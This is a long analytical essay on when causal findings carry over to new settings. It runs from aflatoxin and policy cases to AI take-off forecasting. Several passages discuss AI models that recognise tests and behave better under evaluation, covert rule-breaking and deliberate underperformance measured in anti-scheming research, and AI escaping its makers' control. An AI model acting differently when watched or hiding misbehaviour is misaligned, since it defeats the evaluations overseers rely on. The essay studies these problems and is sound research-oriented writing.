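Steel proposes working out the mechanism in the animal, then comparing it with the human one only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Late stages are especially useful because an early difference matters only if it changes something later. If every path from the poison to the cancer runs through one late stage, a comparison at that stage will also detect any earlier differences that matter.

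His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce. It causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Researchers therefore compared how rats, mice and people break aflatoxin down. The first phase is similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and people don't. In rats, the product then attaches to DNA and causes a particular mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in a dish. They concluded that the rat is a better guide to people than the mouse.

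Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that Steel's reasoning is still circular. They think the studies of human metabolism needed for the comparison made the rat studies redundant. But the rat studies were still needed, because they showed that the mutations lead to tumours in a living body, which studies of cells in a dish can't show. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, states the requirement for avoiding circularity more exactly, saying that what we know about the new case must not be enough to settle the question by itself. The human cell studies seem to meet this requirement.

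A better objection, from Howick and colleagues, is that researchers may miss part of the mechanism. Doctors once reasoned that drugs which suppress extra heartbeats would prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack. Researchers tested this in a trial with 1,827 patients and stopped the drugs after ten months. Among patients on two of the drugs, 4.5% had died of irregular heartbeats or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% on a placebo. The drugs had activated another mechanism that nobody had suspected and that a comparison at the expected stage would not have revealed.

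Knowing a mechanism can still give good reason for caution. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and liver function declines in frail old people, so doctors could have foreseen the danger. Knowing of that one difference would have been enough to make them cautious, but to be confident that the drug was safe for the elderly, they would have had to rule out every important difference.

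Steel's method also supports only a limited conclusion. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* that it supports the claim that a cause works in the same direction in the new case, provided that the cause's effects don't oppose each other and that the mechanism is intact in at least some individuals. The method doesn't determine how large the effect is. For aflatoxin, researchers could say a little more, because human cells had more of the DNA damage than rat cells did. Trott takes this to suggest that the effect is at least as large in people as in rats, though he notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living animals.

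Aflatoxin was also a relatively easy case, because people had already eaten the poison and some had cancer. Khosrowi distinguishes this from predicting the effect of something that nobody has yet tried in the new place. Suppose free bed nets have reduced malaria in one country and an agency wants to distribute them in another. The nets will work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people may use them for fishing instead. Before anyone distributes nets in the second country, statistics from there can't show what people would do with them.

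The agency can still test parts of the mechanism without a full trial in the new country. It can expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask people how they would use a net. Their answers may be mistaken or dishonest, but they provide some information.

### Regularities that depend on an arrangement

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks findings often fail to carry over because a regularity usually depends on an arrangement of parts staying stable enough to keep producing it. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine. In a toaster, for example, pressing the lever reliably browns the bread, but only while the heating wires, timer and power supply stay as they are.

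Howick and colleagues discuss her example of a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It gave mothers advice and young children extra food, and severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Children's bodies presumably use food in much the same way in both places, but families handled food differently. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law, not the mother, made decisions about food. Other family members often ate the food supplied for the children.

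This explanation came afterwards, and Howick and colleagues doubt that having it earlier would have been enough. Husbands and mothers-in-law might have become resentful and abusive if the programme had given the food directly to mothers. According to 陳 (2015), in *How to Move across the Boundaries*, Steel objects that Cartwright's approach amounts to simple induction. Her account tells a forecaster what to look for, but it doesn't make it easier to find out whether the arrangement is the same in the new place.

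A scaling law also depends on an arrangement. Marin's forecast of loss succeeded while the team kept its training recipe fixed. Kaplan's exponent partly reflected features of his set-up that mattered much less in larger models. Von Foerster's forecast depended on better technology leading to more births than deaths, and that link was missing in the new situation.

### When people respond to a policy

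Sometimes the attempt to use a regularity destroys the arrangement behind it. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic forecasting in 1976. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose unemployment u, in per cent, depends on inflation π and on the inflation that people expect, πᵉ:

u = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

As long as people expect 2% inflation, the data show a simple trade-off. Unemployment is 6% when inflation is 2%, and 4% when inflation is 6%. A government might therefore decide to keep inflation at 6%. At first unemployment falls to 4%, in line with the data. But people come to expect 6% inflation and take it into account when they agree on wages and prices. Actual and expected inflation are then equal again, and unemployment returns to 6%.

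The fitted relation was accurate while expectations stayed the same. In Russo's account of the Lucas critique, a model may forecast well in the short run and still fail to predict a policy's effects, because the policy changes how people make decisions. Steel calls such policies structure-altering interventions.

Trott recounts one of Steel's examples, an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first both rich and poor villagers were better off. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the next crop, and they found it better to rent machines than to hire workers. Poor villagers lost wages, and landowners had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses they had once used to secure labour. An accurate study of the early results would have misled readers about the later ones.

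Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things that a policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. This works only if those things do stay the same. In AI, developers respond to measurements much as people respond to a policy. Sarma and colleagues observe that benchmarks quickly lose their value, partly because developers optimise for them, so a rise in scores may no longer mean the same rise in ability. They also discuss how forecasts of AI can influence the events they predict. For example, a forecast of rapid progress may attract investment that speeds progress up, or lead governments to slow it down.

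### A formula for carrying an effect across

The statistician and computer scientist Judea Pearl has worked with Elias Bareinboim on stating exactly when an effect carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers usually list threats to a generalisation and leave unstated the assumptions that would justify it. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles may be wrong for New York. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

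P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, do(x) means that someone intervenes to set the treatment to x, and the asterisk marks probabilities in New York. The formula weights the Los Angeles effect in each age group by that group's share of New Yorkers and adds up the results.

The same calculation applies to tests of an AI model. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 10% of all other cases. It classifies 80% of actual tests as tests, but only 5% of real uses as tests.

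| | When it suspects a test | When it doesn't | Overall rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| In testing | 80% × 1% = 0.8% | 20% × 10% = 2% | 2.8% |
| In real use | 5% × 1% = 0.05% | 95% × 10% = 9.5% | 9.55% |

The model misbehaves more than three times as often in use as in testing, although it responds to each kind of situation the same way in both. More tests of the same sort would only measure the 2.8% rate found in testing more precisely.

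### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. Given one test and one real use at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher probability of being a test 83% of the time. People scored 92%, and guessing would give 50%. But a model that can recognise tests when asked may not do so unprompted, or may do so and behave the same way regardless.

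*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. After OpenAI's o3 model was trained to reason about rules against such actions, its rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions and its absence increases them. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

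This supports the central assumption of the invented example, that suspecting a test makes a model behave better. It doesn't provide the example's other numbers, especially the share of real uses that a model mistakes for tests. The measurements come from 2025 models, and more capable models may well recognise more tests.

The transport formula has further conditions, and Pearl and Bareinboim show how it fails when they aren't met. Suppose the trial in Los Angeles had recorded people's language skills instead of their age, and that language skills vary with age but have no influence on the treatment. The original result needs no correction if New Yorkers merely learn the language younger, but it does need one if New Yorkers are older. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so choosing the right formula requires knowing why the cities differ.

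Evaluators face this difficulty when they read a model's reasoning for mentions of a test, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Suppose the invented model mentions its suspicion half the time. In testing, the cases without a mention then include many in which it silently suspects a test, so it misbehaves in only 4% of the cases without a mention. In real use, 97.5% of cases contain no mention. An evaluator who applied the formula to mentions would predict that the model misbehaves in 3.9% of real cases, but the true rate is 9.55%.

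The formula also goes wrong if x changes z. Suppose a developer gives the model safety training that only makes it better at recognising tests, so that it suspects 95% of them. Misbehaviour in testing falls from 2.8% to 1.45%. If the model still mistakes only 5% of real uses for tests, its behaviour in real use hasn't improved. To predict the effect of the training, the developer needs to know how often the trained model suspects a test in real use, because the rate from before training is out of date.

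Finally, the 10% has to be the same in both settings. It comes from the tests that the model failed to recognise as tests, and those may offer fewer temptations than real work does. Khosrowi explains that reweighting corrects only for how common each condition is. The strength of an effect, or its mechanism, may also differ between two places. In his example, extra lessons help pupils in one school system but make pupils in another feel stigmatised and do worse. Researchers could not discover this from any set of weights calculated in the first system.

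Pearl and Bareinboim handle such differences by drawing a diagram of causes and marking every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both. Researchers can then use the diagram to calculate whether the effect carries over and what to measure in the new setting. If every variable is marked, the trial provides no information about the new setting. The method makes the assumptions explicit but can't show that they are true.

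When misbehaviour is common and mild, a developer can largely avoid this circle by checking a sample of real conversations. The circle is a serious problem when the misbehaviour is rare, or so harmful that the developer can't risk waiting for it to happen.

### New values and new variables

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) uses "hyperpolation" to mean predicting what happens when something that was fixed in the data changes. Suppose all the data points lie on a line in a plane. Interpolation estimates values between the points, extrapolation estimates values further along the line, and hyperpolation estimates values off the line.

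On a chart of size against text, the Cerebras models lie almost on a straight line, because their ratio of tokens to parameters stayed at about 20. A prediction for a larger model with the same ratio is an extrapolation. Pythia lies well off the line, and predicting its loss from the Cerebras models alone is essentially hyperpolation. (The ratios weren't all exactly 20, so strictly the points don't quite lie on a line, but deviations that small reveal almost nothing about the rest of the plane.)

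It may seem impossible to say anything about a direction in which there are no data. Ord shows that it sometimes is possible, with a wavy curve that follows the formula

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The number 400 in cos(√(x² + 400)) looks arbitrary. Replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), which describes circular ripples spreading out from a point. The original curve is a slice through these ripples at y = 20. The formula for the ripples is simpler because it has no arbitrary number. Ord suspects that hyperpolation has a definite best answer only in cases like this, apart from the simple assumption that the new variable makes no difference.

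As with curves through a few points, other answers always fit the data equally well. Adding c(y − 20) to the formula, with any value of c, doesn't change its values on the slice, where y = 20. Choosing c = 0 relies on a preference for simplicity or on some knowledge of water.

Ord adds that leaving a variable out of a formula is safe only if it was constant in the data. Otherwise, changes that seem to come from a variable in the formula may come from the omitted one. But if the omitted variable was constant, the data don't show what happens when it changes. In the unemployment example, expected inflation was left out of the formula and was constant until the government's policy changed it.

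New values of a familiar variable aren't necessarily safe either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a result from Bayesian statistics about two solutions that a network might learn from n examples. To a good approximation, the more probable solution is the one with the lower value of

nℓ + λ log n

where ℓ is its average loss and λ measures its complexity. In another invented example, a simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher than a complex one and a λ lower by 10. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution's extra loss adds 10 to its total and its simplicity saves 92, so it wins. With a million, the extra loss adds 1,000 and the simplicity saves only 138, so the complex solution wins. The change comes at about 117,000 examples. A study of networks trained on less data than that could be quite wrong about those trained on more, although only the amount of data has changed. Whether ordinary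 training follows this rule is still a hypothesis.

The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is also less useful when there are many variables. According to *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), a new data point in such cases almost always lies outside the region enclosed by the old ones, unless the number of old points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Yet many models do well on new data, so being outside that region is a poor predictor of failure. It matters more whether the new point differs in a way that affects the result.

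### Which kind of step take-off would be

Forecasting a take-off would require both extrapolation and hyperpolation. The share of code that AI systems write has already changed a great deal, so forecasting what happens when it reaches 100% is extrapolation. But people have always chosen the research questions and judged the results. In a take-off, AI systems would do both, and forecasting the effect of that change requires hyperpolation.

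Research labour and computing hardware have both varied widely, but leading companies have expanded them together, much as the Cerebras team increased model size and training text together. In many accounts of take-off, AI systems multiply the research labour while the hardware stays nearly fixed. That combination would be far from any in the data.

Two simple formulas show how much this could matter. Let L be the amount of research labour and K the amount of hardware, each measured relative to its present level. Suppose the speed of progress is either √(L × K) or whichever of L and K is smaller. As long as L and K grow at the same rate, the formulas give the same result, so no amount of data from such a period could show which is right. If labour then increases a hundredfold and hardware stays the same, progress is ten times as fast by the first formula and no faster by the second. Ord's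 preference for simplicity doesn't help much here, since both formulas are simple.

King and Zeng warn in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that, far from the data, even a model that fits well may give conclusions that come mostly from its assumptions. In this example, the conclusion depends entirely on whether labour can substitute for hardware. The economist Robin Hanson advises forecasters to rely on ideas that have already worked in familiar cases, but that doesn't settle which of these formulas to use, because each resembles one that economists use for ordinary production.

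Predicting take-off is also the harder kind of prediction that Khosrowi describes, because nobody has observed AI systems running all of AI research or what would follow. As with the bed nets, researchers can study parts of the mechanism beforehand. A company could give some of its teams much more AI labour without more hardware and compare their progress with that of other teams. This would provide data off the line, as Pythia did for text per parameter. The comparison would be less informative about a whole industry in which AI systems also choose the research questions.

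## The dispute over trusting an untested theory about take-off

Robin Hanson's advice to rely on ideas that have already worked comes from a debate about take-off that he had with Eliezer Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve its own abilities so rapidly ("foom") that it would overtake everyone else, and Hanson thought this unlikely. Nobody had observed such an event, so they also had to argue about which theories to trust without data.

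### Test near, apply far

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to develop tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to itself and then take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who explained in 1962 how people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team gave the public its first look at a computer mouse in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over any industry. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He saw no reason to expect more from a small team of AI minds.

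Yudkowsky thought that the loop in Engelbart's case was too weak. He calls a chain of processes recursive if its final product changes the first process, as when minds design better minds. A computer mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't make her more intelligent. Hanson answered that ordinary economies have many feedback loops. For example, better transport lets firms trade over wider areas and specialise more, and specialised firms then improve transport. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement have ever caused a large and lasting rise in the world's growth rate.

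On 3 December 2008 Hanson proposed a rule in a post called "Test Near, Apply Far". MinibearRex (2012), introducing a rerun of the post, summarises it as a warning against inventing abstractions that deal only with distant things. An abstraction is a general idea, such as recursion or diminishing returns, that leaves out the details of particular cases. One of Hanson's examples is prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He tells companies that these markets can forecast the distant future, but that anyone who doubts this should test them on something nearer.

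His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can easily invent theories about a distant subject, and most of these theories will be wrong.
2. The distant subject doesn't yet provide data that would expose the wrong ones.
3. Theories about nearer subjects have had to face data and rival theories, often for decades.
4. Therefore, a forecaster should rely on theories that have survived nearby and put little trust in one invented for the distant subject.

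Hanson preferred to analyze take-off with the economics of growth, because hundreds of researchers had spent decades testing its ideas. He asked for vetting, which is a weaker requirement than proof and comes in degrees. Confidence in a theory should be lower if researchers have vetted it less, or if the new subject differs more from those they vetted it on. A theory can still fail after succeeding on similar subjects, as von Foerster's curve did after about three decades of doing well.

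Yudkowsky objected that data support growth economics less than they seem to. One influential model treats a new idea as a combination of old ones. A hundred ideas taken three at a time give 161,700 combinations, and a thousand give about 166 million, so there are soon far more combinations than people can explore. Any other theory that implies this would fit the data equally well, so the fit doesn't support the claim that new ideas are combinations of old ones.

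He made the same point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The doubling might depend on the passing of time, on growing investment, or on the work of researchers who think at a fixed speed. All three readings fit the past, but they would differ if the researchers themselves ran on the latest chips. The doubling time would stay the same under the first reading, while under the simplest version of the third, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, as on von Foerster's curve.

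Hanson had already applied a simple growth model to machine workers in a 1998 paper. Yudkowsky complained that it left out minds that think faster than people, and asked how many new assumptions an economist could add before a vetted model became an unvetted one. Hanson replied that the standard approach uses a single quantity for labour that covers the number of workers, their hours and their speed. He named no limit on new assumptions, which is reasonable if a model can be more or less vetted. But then the rule gives little help in choosing between his extension of growth theory and Yudkowsky's extension of Moore's law, because both start from familiar data and go far beyond them.

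In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson later wrote that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use unvetted abstractions. He suggests checking a theory's claims against examples and comparing what related theories imply about the same case. One reader replied that medicine before the twentieth century also had learned and respected experts, who got most things wrong. Scrutiny by many experts helps only if something other than their opinions, such as an experiment, can correct them.

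### The arrival of human intelligence

Yudkowsky tested Hanson's rule on a past event. He asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions that they could have tested before it existed. The argument behind his question is this:

1. The arrival of human intelligence transformed the Earth.
2. No earlier event was similar enough to test a theory of it.
3. An observer who trusted only tested theories would therefore have been unprepared.
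4. AI more intelligent than people may be another change of this kind, so the rule could fail again.

Hanson answered that it is very hard to say what evidence such an observer would have had. He accepted that some possible observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job.

This answer is consistent with his rule, which is about how much confidence a theory deserves. A theory can be true before anyone has good reason to believe it. If our observer had thought of a hundred untested theories about the Earth's future, one of them might have described humans correctly, but the observer would have had no way to tell which one. Yudkowsky's example does show that we shouldn't be reassured when tested theories don't predict an upheaval, because they might not predict it even if it were about to happen.

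Yudkowsky looked for evidence from related cases where he could. The human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and he took this as a sign that natural selection had not met steeply diminishing returns in producing greater intelligence. Hanson thought that a single factor of four was far from enough to show this.

Yudkowsky also argued, without using data, that a self-improving AI would probably either stall or explode, because growth at a pace people could follow would require its returns to fall within a narrow range. Hanson compared this to a start-up that needs a million dollars and has many possible models of demand for its product. In about half of the models it fails, and in the other half it soon makes billions. Its founders argue that investors should pay even if there is only a 0.1% chance that one of the fast models is right. That chance would be worth two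 million dollars if the profit were two billion, but very few million-dollar investments ever return billions, and counting models can't replace that record. Yudkowsky replied that some companies do succeed on this scale. Hanson agreed that explosions happen, but said that being able to model one is little evidence that it will occur.

### A demand for advance predictions

In 2021 Yudkowsky had a long written discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, partly about expected utility theory. The theory describes an agent that gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies the value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. An agent whose preferences don't fit the theory can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone with an apple would pay a cent to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple.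 After three trades she has an apple again and three cents less.

The theory doesn't imply anything about how fast AI will improve. Yudkowsky uses it to predict what a very capable AI would do, and he expects an AI that can solve many new kinds of problem to weigh outcomes and plans roughly as the theory describes. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had relied too much on one powerful abstraction, self-improvement, in the earlier debate and was now doing the same with another.

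As Ngo and Yudkowsky developed the disagreement, Ngo's argument was roughly this:

1. A deep theory should have consequences in unexpected places, as the theory of evolution did.
2. People easily overrate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.
3. Yudkowsky could name no successful advance prediction that expected utility theory had made about intelligent agents.
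4. Its claims about advanced AI therefore don't yet deserve great confidence.

Yudkowsky's argument was different:

1. The theory describes a very simple pattern, and a simple pattern can extend to cases that are only weakly similar.
2. It fits the two examples of general problem-solving that we have, natural selection and human beings.
3. Its predictions about people sound empty only because common sense made them first.
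4. We should therefore expect it to cover advanced AI as well, though with less confidence than we have in a law of physics.

To support the third premise, Yudkowsky pointed out that evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. This follows from the theory, even though a critic may dismiss it as common sense, and organisms might instead have enjoyed rolling down hills. Similarly, expected utility theory predicts that people who want money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making it. His most striking example was that people reached the Moon even though evolution had shaped them for life on the savanna.

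Yudkowsky is right that known facts can support a theory, as Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's. But Newton's theory had failed to account for that orbit, whereas almost any theory of human behaviour implies that people want some things more than others. The Moon landing is better evidence, though it has more than one possible explanation. Later in the conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the rise of humans in general, and Ngo attributed part of it to a sudden change in culture that won't happen again when developers train an AI.

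Yudkowsky also thought that Ngo's demand was impractical. He said that someone lost in a forest should try to work out which way is north, without regretting that no theory of the forest has passed a controlled experiment. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so he wanted to examine the theory that implied they were lost.

Near the end, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo held other theories to the same standard. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had written an essay arguing for a more gradual take-off. According to Yudkowsky, much of that essay explained why its theories shouldn't have to fit the pace of human evolution. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about Hanson's standards in 2008. The complaint is fair, but applying the same standard to Christiano's theories would mean trusting them less, which wouldn't make expected utility theory any better supported.

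Ngo later explained that he was asking what outsiders should believe. Yudkowsky may have good reasons to trust his own intuitions, but an outsider can't inspect them and meets many people who are just as confident. Suppose one in twenty such people has a correct theory. If a correct theory has a 90% chance of passing some test and a wrong one has a 5% chance, a theory that passes is 49% likely to be correct, up from 5%.

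### Bacteria and engines

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, continued the argument in the comments with a prediction about bacteria, and said he had seen no experimental results on it. Bacteria need several resources, such as energy, amino acids and fats for their membranes, and they can often convert one into another and back. They shouldn't run both conversions at once, because that would waste energy. According to Wentworth, utility theory extends this idea to any number of reactions. At any moment, we should be able to assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

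A small example shows what this rules out. Suppose a cell can turn substance A into B, B into C and C back into A, and each step uses energy with a value of e. If a, b and c are the values of the three substances, the cell can run all three reactions only if

a + e ≤ b, b + e ≤ c and c + e ≤ a

Adding these gives 3e ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy has any value, so the cell must suppress at least one of the reactions. If it ran all three, it would be like the person who pays to swap her fruit until she has an apple again.

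Wentworth expected a few exceptions. A cell may use energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, and his simple model doesn't include the benefit of either. He wrote that if the prediction failed, biologists would probably discover that the cell was using its resources for something useful that they hadn't understood.

One commenter worried that this made the theory impossible to refute, since it could survive even a failed prediction. Wentworth replied that he meant the second claim as a prediction too. If biologists examined an exception and found nothing new, this would count heavily against the theory. Each exception therefore leads to a specific claim that can fail, which an ad hoc hypothesis does not provide. Biochemists know of reactions that seem to undo each other and waste energy, called futile cycles, and have found that some serve a purpose, such as producing heat.

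It is hard to know when to stop looking, because a use that nobody has found may still exist. Wentworth's reply would be a better test if he specified beforehand what counts as a use and how long biologists should search.

Another commenter compared the theory to thermodynamics, which sets a limit on engines that turn heat into work. Their efficiency can't exceed

1 − T_c/T_h

where T_h is the temperature of the heat source and T_c that of the cold surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With a source at 500 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is 40%. If someone exhibited an engine that seemed to do better, this commenter would look for a hidden source of energy before doubting thermodynamics. It would take many such engines, or a new theory that explained them as well as the old results, to change the commenter's mind.

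Physicists can respond in this way because thermodynamics has an excellent record. In 1849 James Thomson used Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines to predict that pressure lowers the freezing point of water, by about 0.0075 °C for each additional atmosphere. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, measured the effect the following year, and his results closely matched the prediction. Ngo wanted this kind of success, where a theory about engines led to a numerical prediction about ice. Expected utility theory has no comparable result about minds, so an apparent exception should reduce our confidence in it much more. Yudkowsky made a weaker claim than the commenter. He told Ngo that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, they wouldn't be having the debate.

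A further comment corrected the comparison by noting that the limit applies only to heat engines. An electric motor can be more than 90% efficient without breaking any physical law. Anyone using the limit therefore has to know both that thermodynamics is true and what kind of engine they are dealing with.

### A true theory and a new subject

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will act as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition rules out circular preferences like those in the fruit example. Nobody in this dispute rejects the theorem, which is part of expected utility theory. It is true whether or not any AI system meets the conditions.

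Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in the comments. He argued that probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity are different kinds of ideas, and that we shouldn't expect both to lead to a discovery like that of Neptune. It would have been odd to ask Newton for proof that calculus was powerful enough to predict the planets' motions. The right question was whether the planets moved as his equations required. In the same way, he wanted Ngo to ask how we know that a real system will resemble the abstraction.

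Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense outside the artificial cases for which mathematicians had defined it. Elsewhere, it may be only a suggestive metaphor. Money flows, for example, but this doesn't mean the theory of fluids applies to the economy. He wanted advance predictions mainly because people can't reliably derive them from a metaphor.

Successful computer programs built on expected utility theory don't settle the matter either, because they show that engineers can build a system around the theory, but not that a network trained in some other way will come to follow it. Ngo accepted that probability theory had led to new predictions, and gave the central limit theorem as an example. Yudkowsky answered that every algorithm built on expected utility should then count in his favour, though he considered this an easy kind of success. A commenter suggested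 reinforcement learning as an example. Some reinforcement learning programs estimate the value of each situation and adjust the estimates until each equals the immediate reward plus the value of the best situation they can reach next. DeepMind used this method to play Atari games. Ngo found the example helpful but wanted more time to judge it.

One commenter argued that thermodynamics follows from deeper facts, such as the symmetries of physical laws, so a critic of thermodynamics has to find a mistake in the derivation or show that those facts are wrong. For expected utility, the corresponding facts would be about how training affects a network's preferences, and these are much less well established than the laws of physics. The commenter also thought critics should identify a specific difference between AI and the cases where the theory works. Ngo objected that this puts the burden of proof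 in the wrong place. If we had to accept every grand theory until someone found such a difference, we would also have to accept theories that link AI to capitalism or cultural evolution.

Ngo is right about the burden of proof, for the same reason that a toxicologist can't simply assume that people are like rats. But once both sides name specific differences, those differences can be investigated. When Ngo mentioned the change in human culture, Yudkowsky answered that developers can run more and more of an AI, whereas human brains can't be enlarged or joined together. Both differences are real, and they support opposite conclusions. Wentworth added that a system can avoid waste without pursuing goals much, or pursue goals without avoiding much waste. Even if his prediction about bacteria is correct, it won't show that a trained network makes long-range plans.

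### The record since 2008

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that AI might advance very quickly by improving itself. By 2021 AI had advanced a great deal, but mainly because people had trained larger networks with more computing power. Yudkowsky admits that he concentrated on the most interesting way for Hanson to be wrong and overlooked the duller possibility that AI would improve quickly before it could redesign itself. He doesn't think this refutes his argument about self-improvement, which in his view was about a later stage. He also accepts that he could be wrong about other matters in a similar way.

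Ngo replied that the forecast had depended on the unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Without that premise, we can't predict what will happen from an argument about self-improvement, even if the argument is correct. Yudkowsky agreed and said that forecasters should learn to state such premises.

Hanson's forecasts have a mixed record too. He expected that people would learn to copy human brains onto computers, which nobody has done. He also expected any jump in growth to be worldwide, since information now spreads too easily for one group to keep a large lead. Several companies have built similar systems by similar methods, which fits his view better than it fits the idea of one project far ahead of the rest. But world economic growth hasn't jumped, so his main claim remains untested.

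When Ngo asked Yudkowsky which AI capabilities he had predicted between 2008 and 2015, Yudkowsky could think of none in particular. He said that his theory wasn't supposed to provide such predictions, except in rare cases. Yet he counted the language model GPT-3 as some evidence for Dario Amodei's views, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction about it. Yudkowsky therefore gave some weight to the standard Ngo was defending.

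Neither side foresaw how uneven AI's abilities would be. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* observes that machines mastered chess, Go and protein folding while remaining far less general than people had expected such machines to be. Yudkowsky said that Go had made him slightly raise his estimate of the gap between the least and most able human thinkers, because programs took a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players.

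The 2021 conversation also included some statements we can now check. Yudkowsky said he expected advanced AI to kill everyone before anyone sold self-driving cars commercially. Two months later he softened this to say he wouldn't be surprised if it happened. Companies now sell rides in driverless cars, so the original statement was wrong, but the softer one is consistent with either outcome. He also said he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI systems could greatly increase world output and people used them to do so. Five years have passed without such an increase, so this expectation hasn't failed.

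Another statement is harder to judge. Yudkowsky suspected that AI without much general intelligence would remain worse at scientific research than even the least able people, and Ngo called this a strong prediction. AI systems now write most of the approved code at Anthropic, which few people could do. A defender of the prediction could say, perhaps correctly, that these systems have become generally intelligent. But the two men hadn't agreed on how to recognise general intelligence, so the result can count either as a failed prediction or as no test of it.

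Yudkowsky still holds that an AI will improve itself explosively if it is intelligent enough and its makers lose control of it. He is most confident about systems much more intelligent than John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, and less sure about systems below that level. If a system clearly above that level escaped control and did not take off, that would be strong evidence against his view, but nobody could run this test safely if he is right.

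## Take-off models and the observations that could test them

Most recent models of take-off start from an equation that economists have long used to study how research drives growth, so they come fairly close to the tested theories that Hanson wanted. Chan and colleagues write it as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures the returns to labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, they make it only 41% faster. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

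growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed staff and a β of 1, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. To keep the growth rate steady, a company has to add researchers fast enough for E^λ to grow as fast as A^β. A then grows λ/β times as fast as E. This returns ratio, r = λ/β, is the most important number in the models. If r is 1.4 and research labour grows by 10% a year, software quality grows by about 14% a year.

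### Closing the loop

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Chan and colleagues then set E = kA, where k is a constant. If A measures how cheaply AI systems run, the reason is simple, because halving the running cost lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. If A measures how cheaply developers can train a system of a given ability, a higher A means better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this is worth just as much, and admit that the assumption is questionable. Either way, the equation becomes

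dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

where c is k^λ. The growth rate is now cA^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, progress speeds up as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving but at a falling rate.

When r is above 1, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(λ − β)), with T = 1/((λ − β)g)

where A₀ is the starting quality and g is the starting growth rate. At time T the software becomes infinitely good. This is the same kind of curve as von Foerster's, and Chan and colleagues don't take the infinity literally either. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually because of physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

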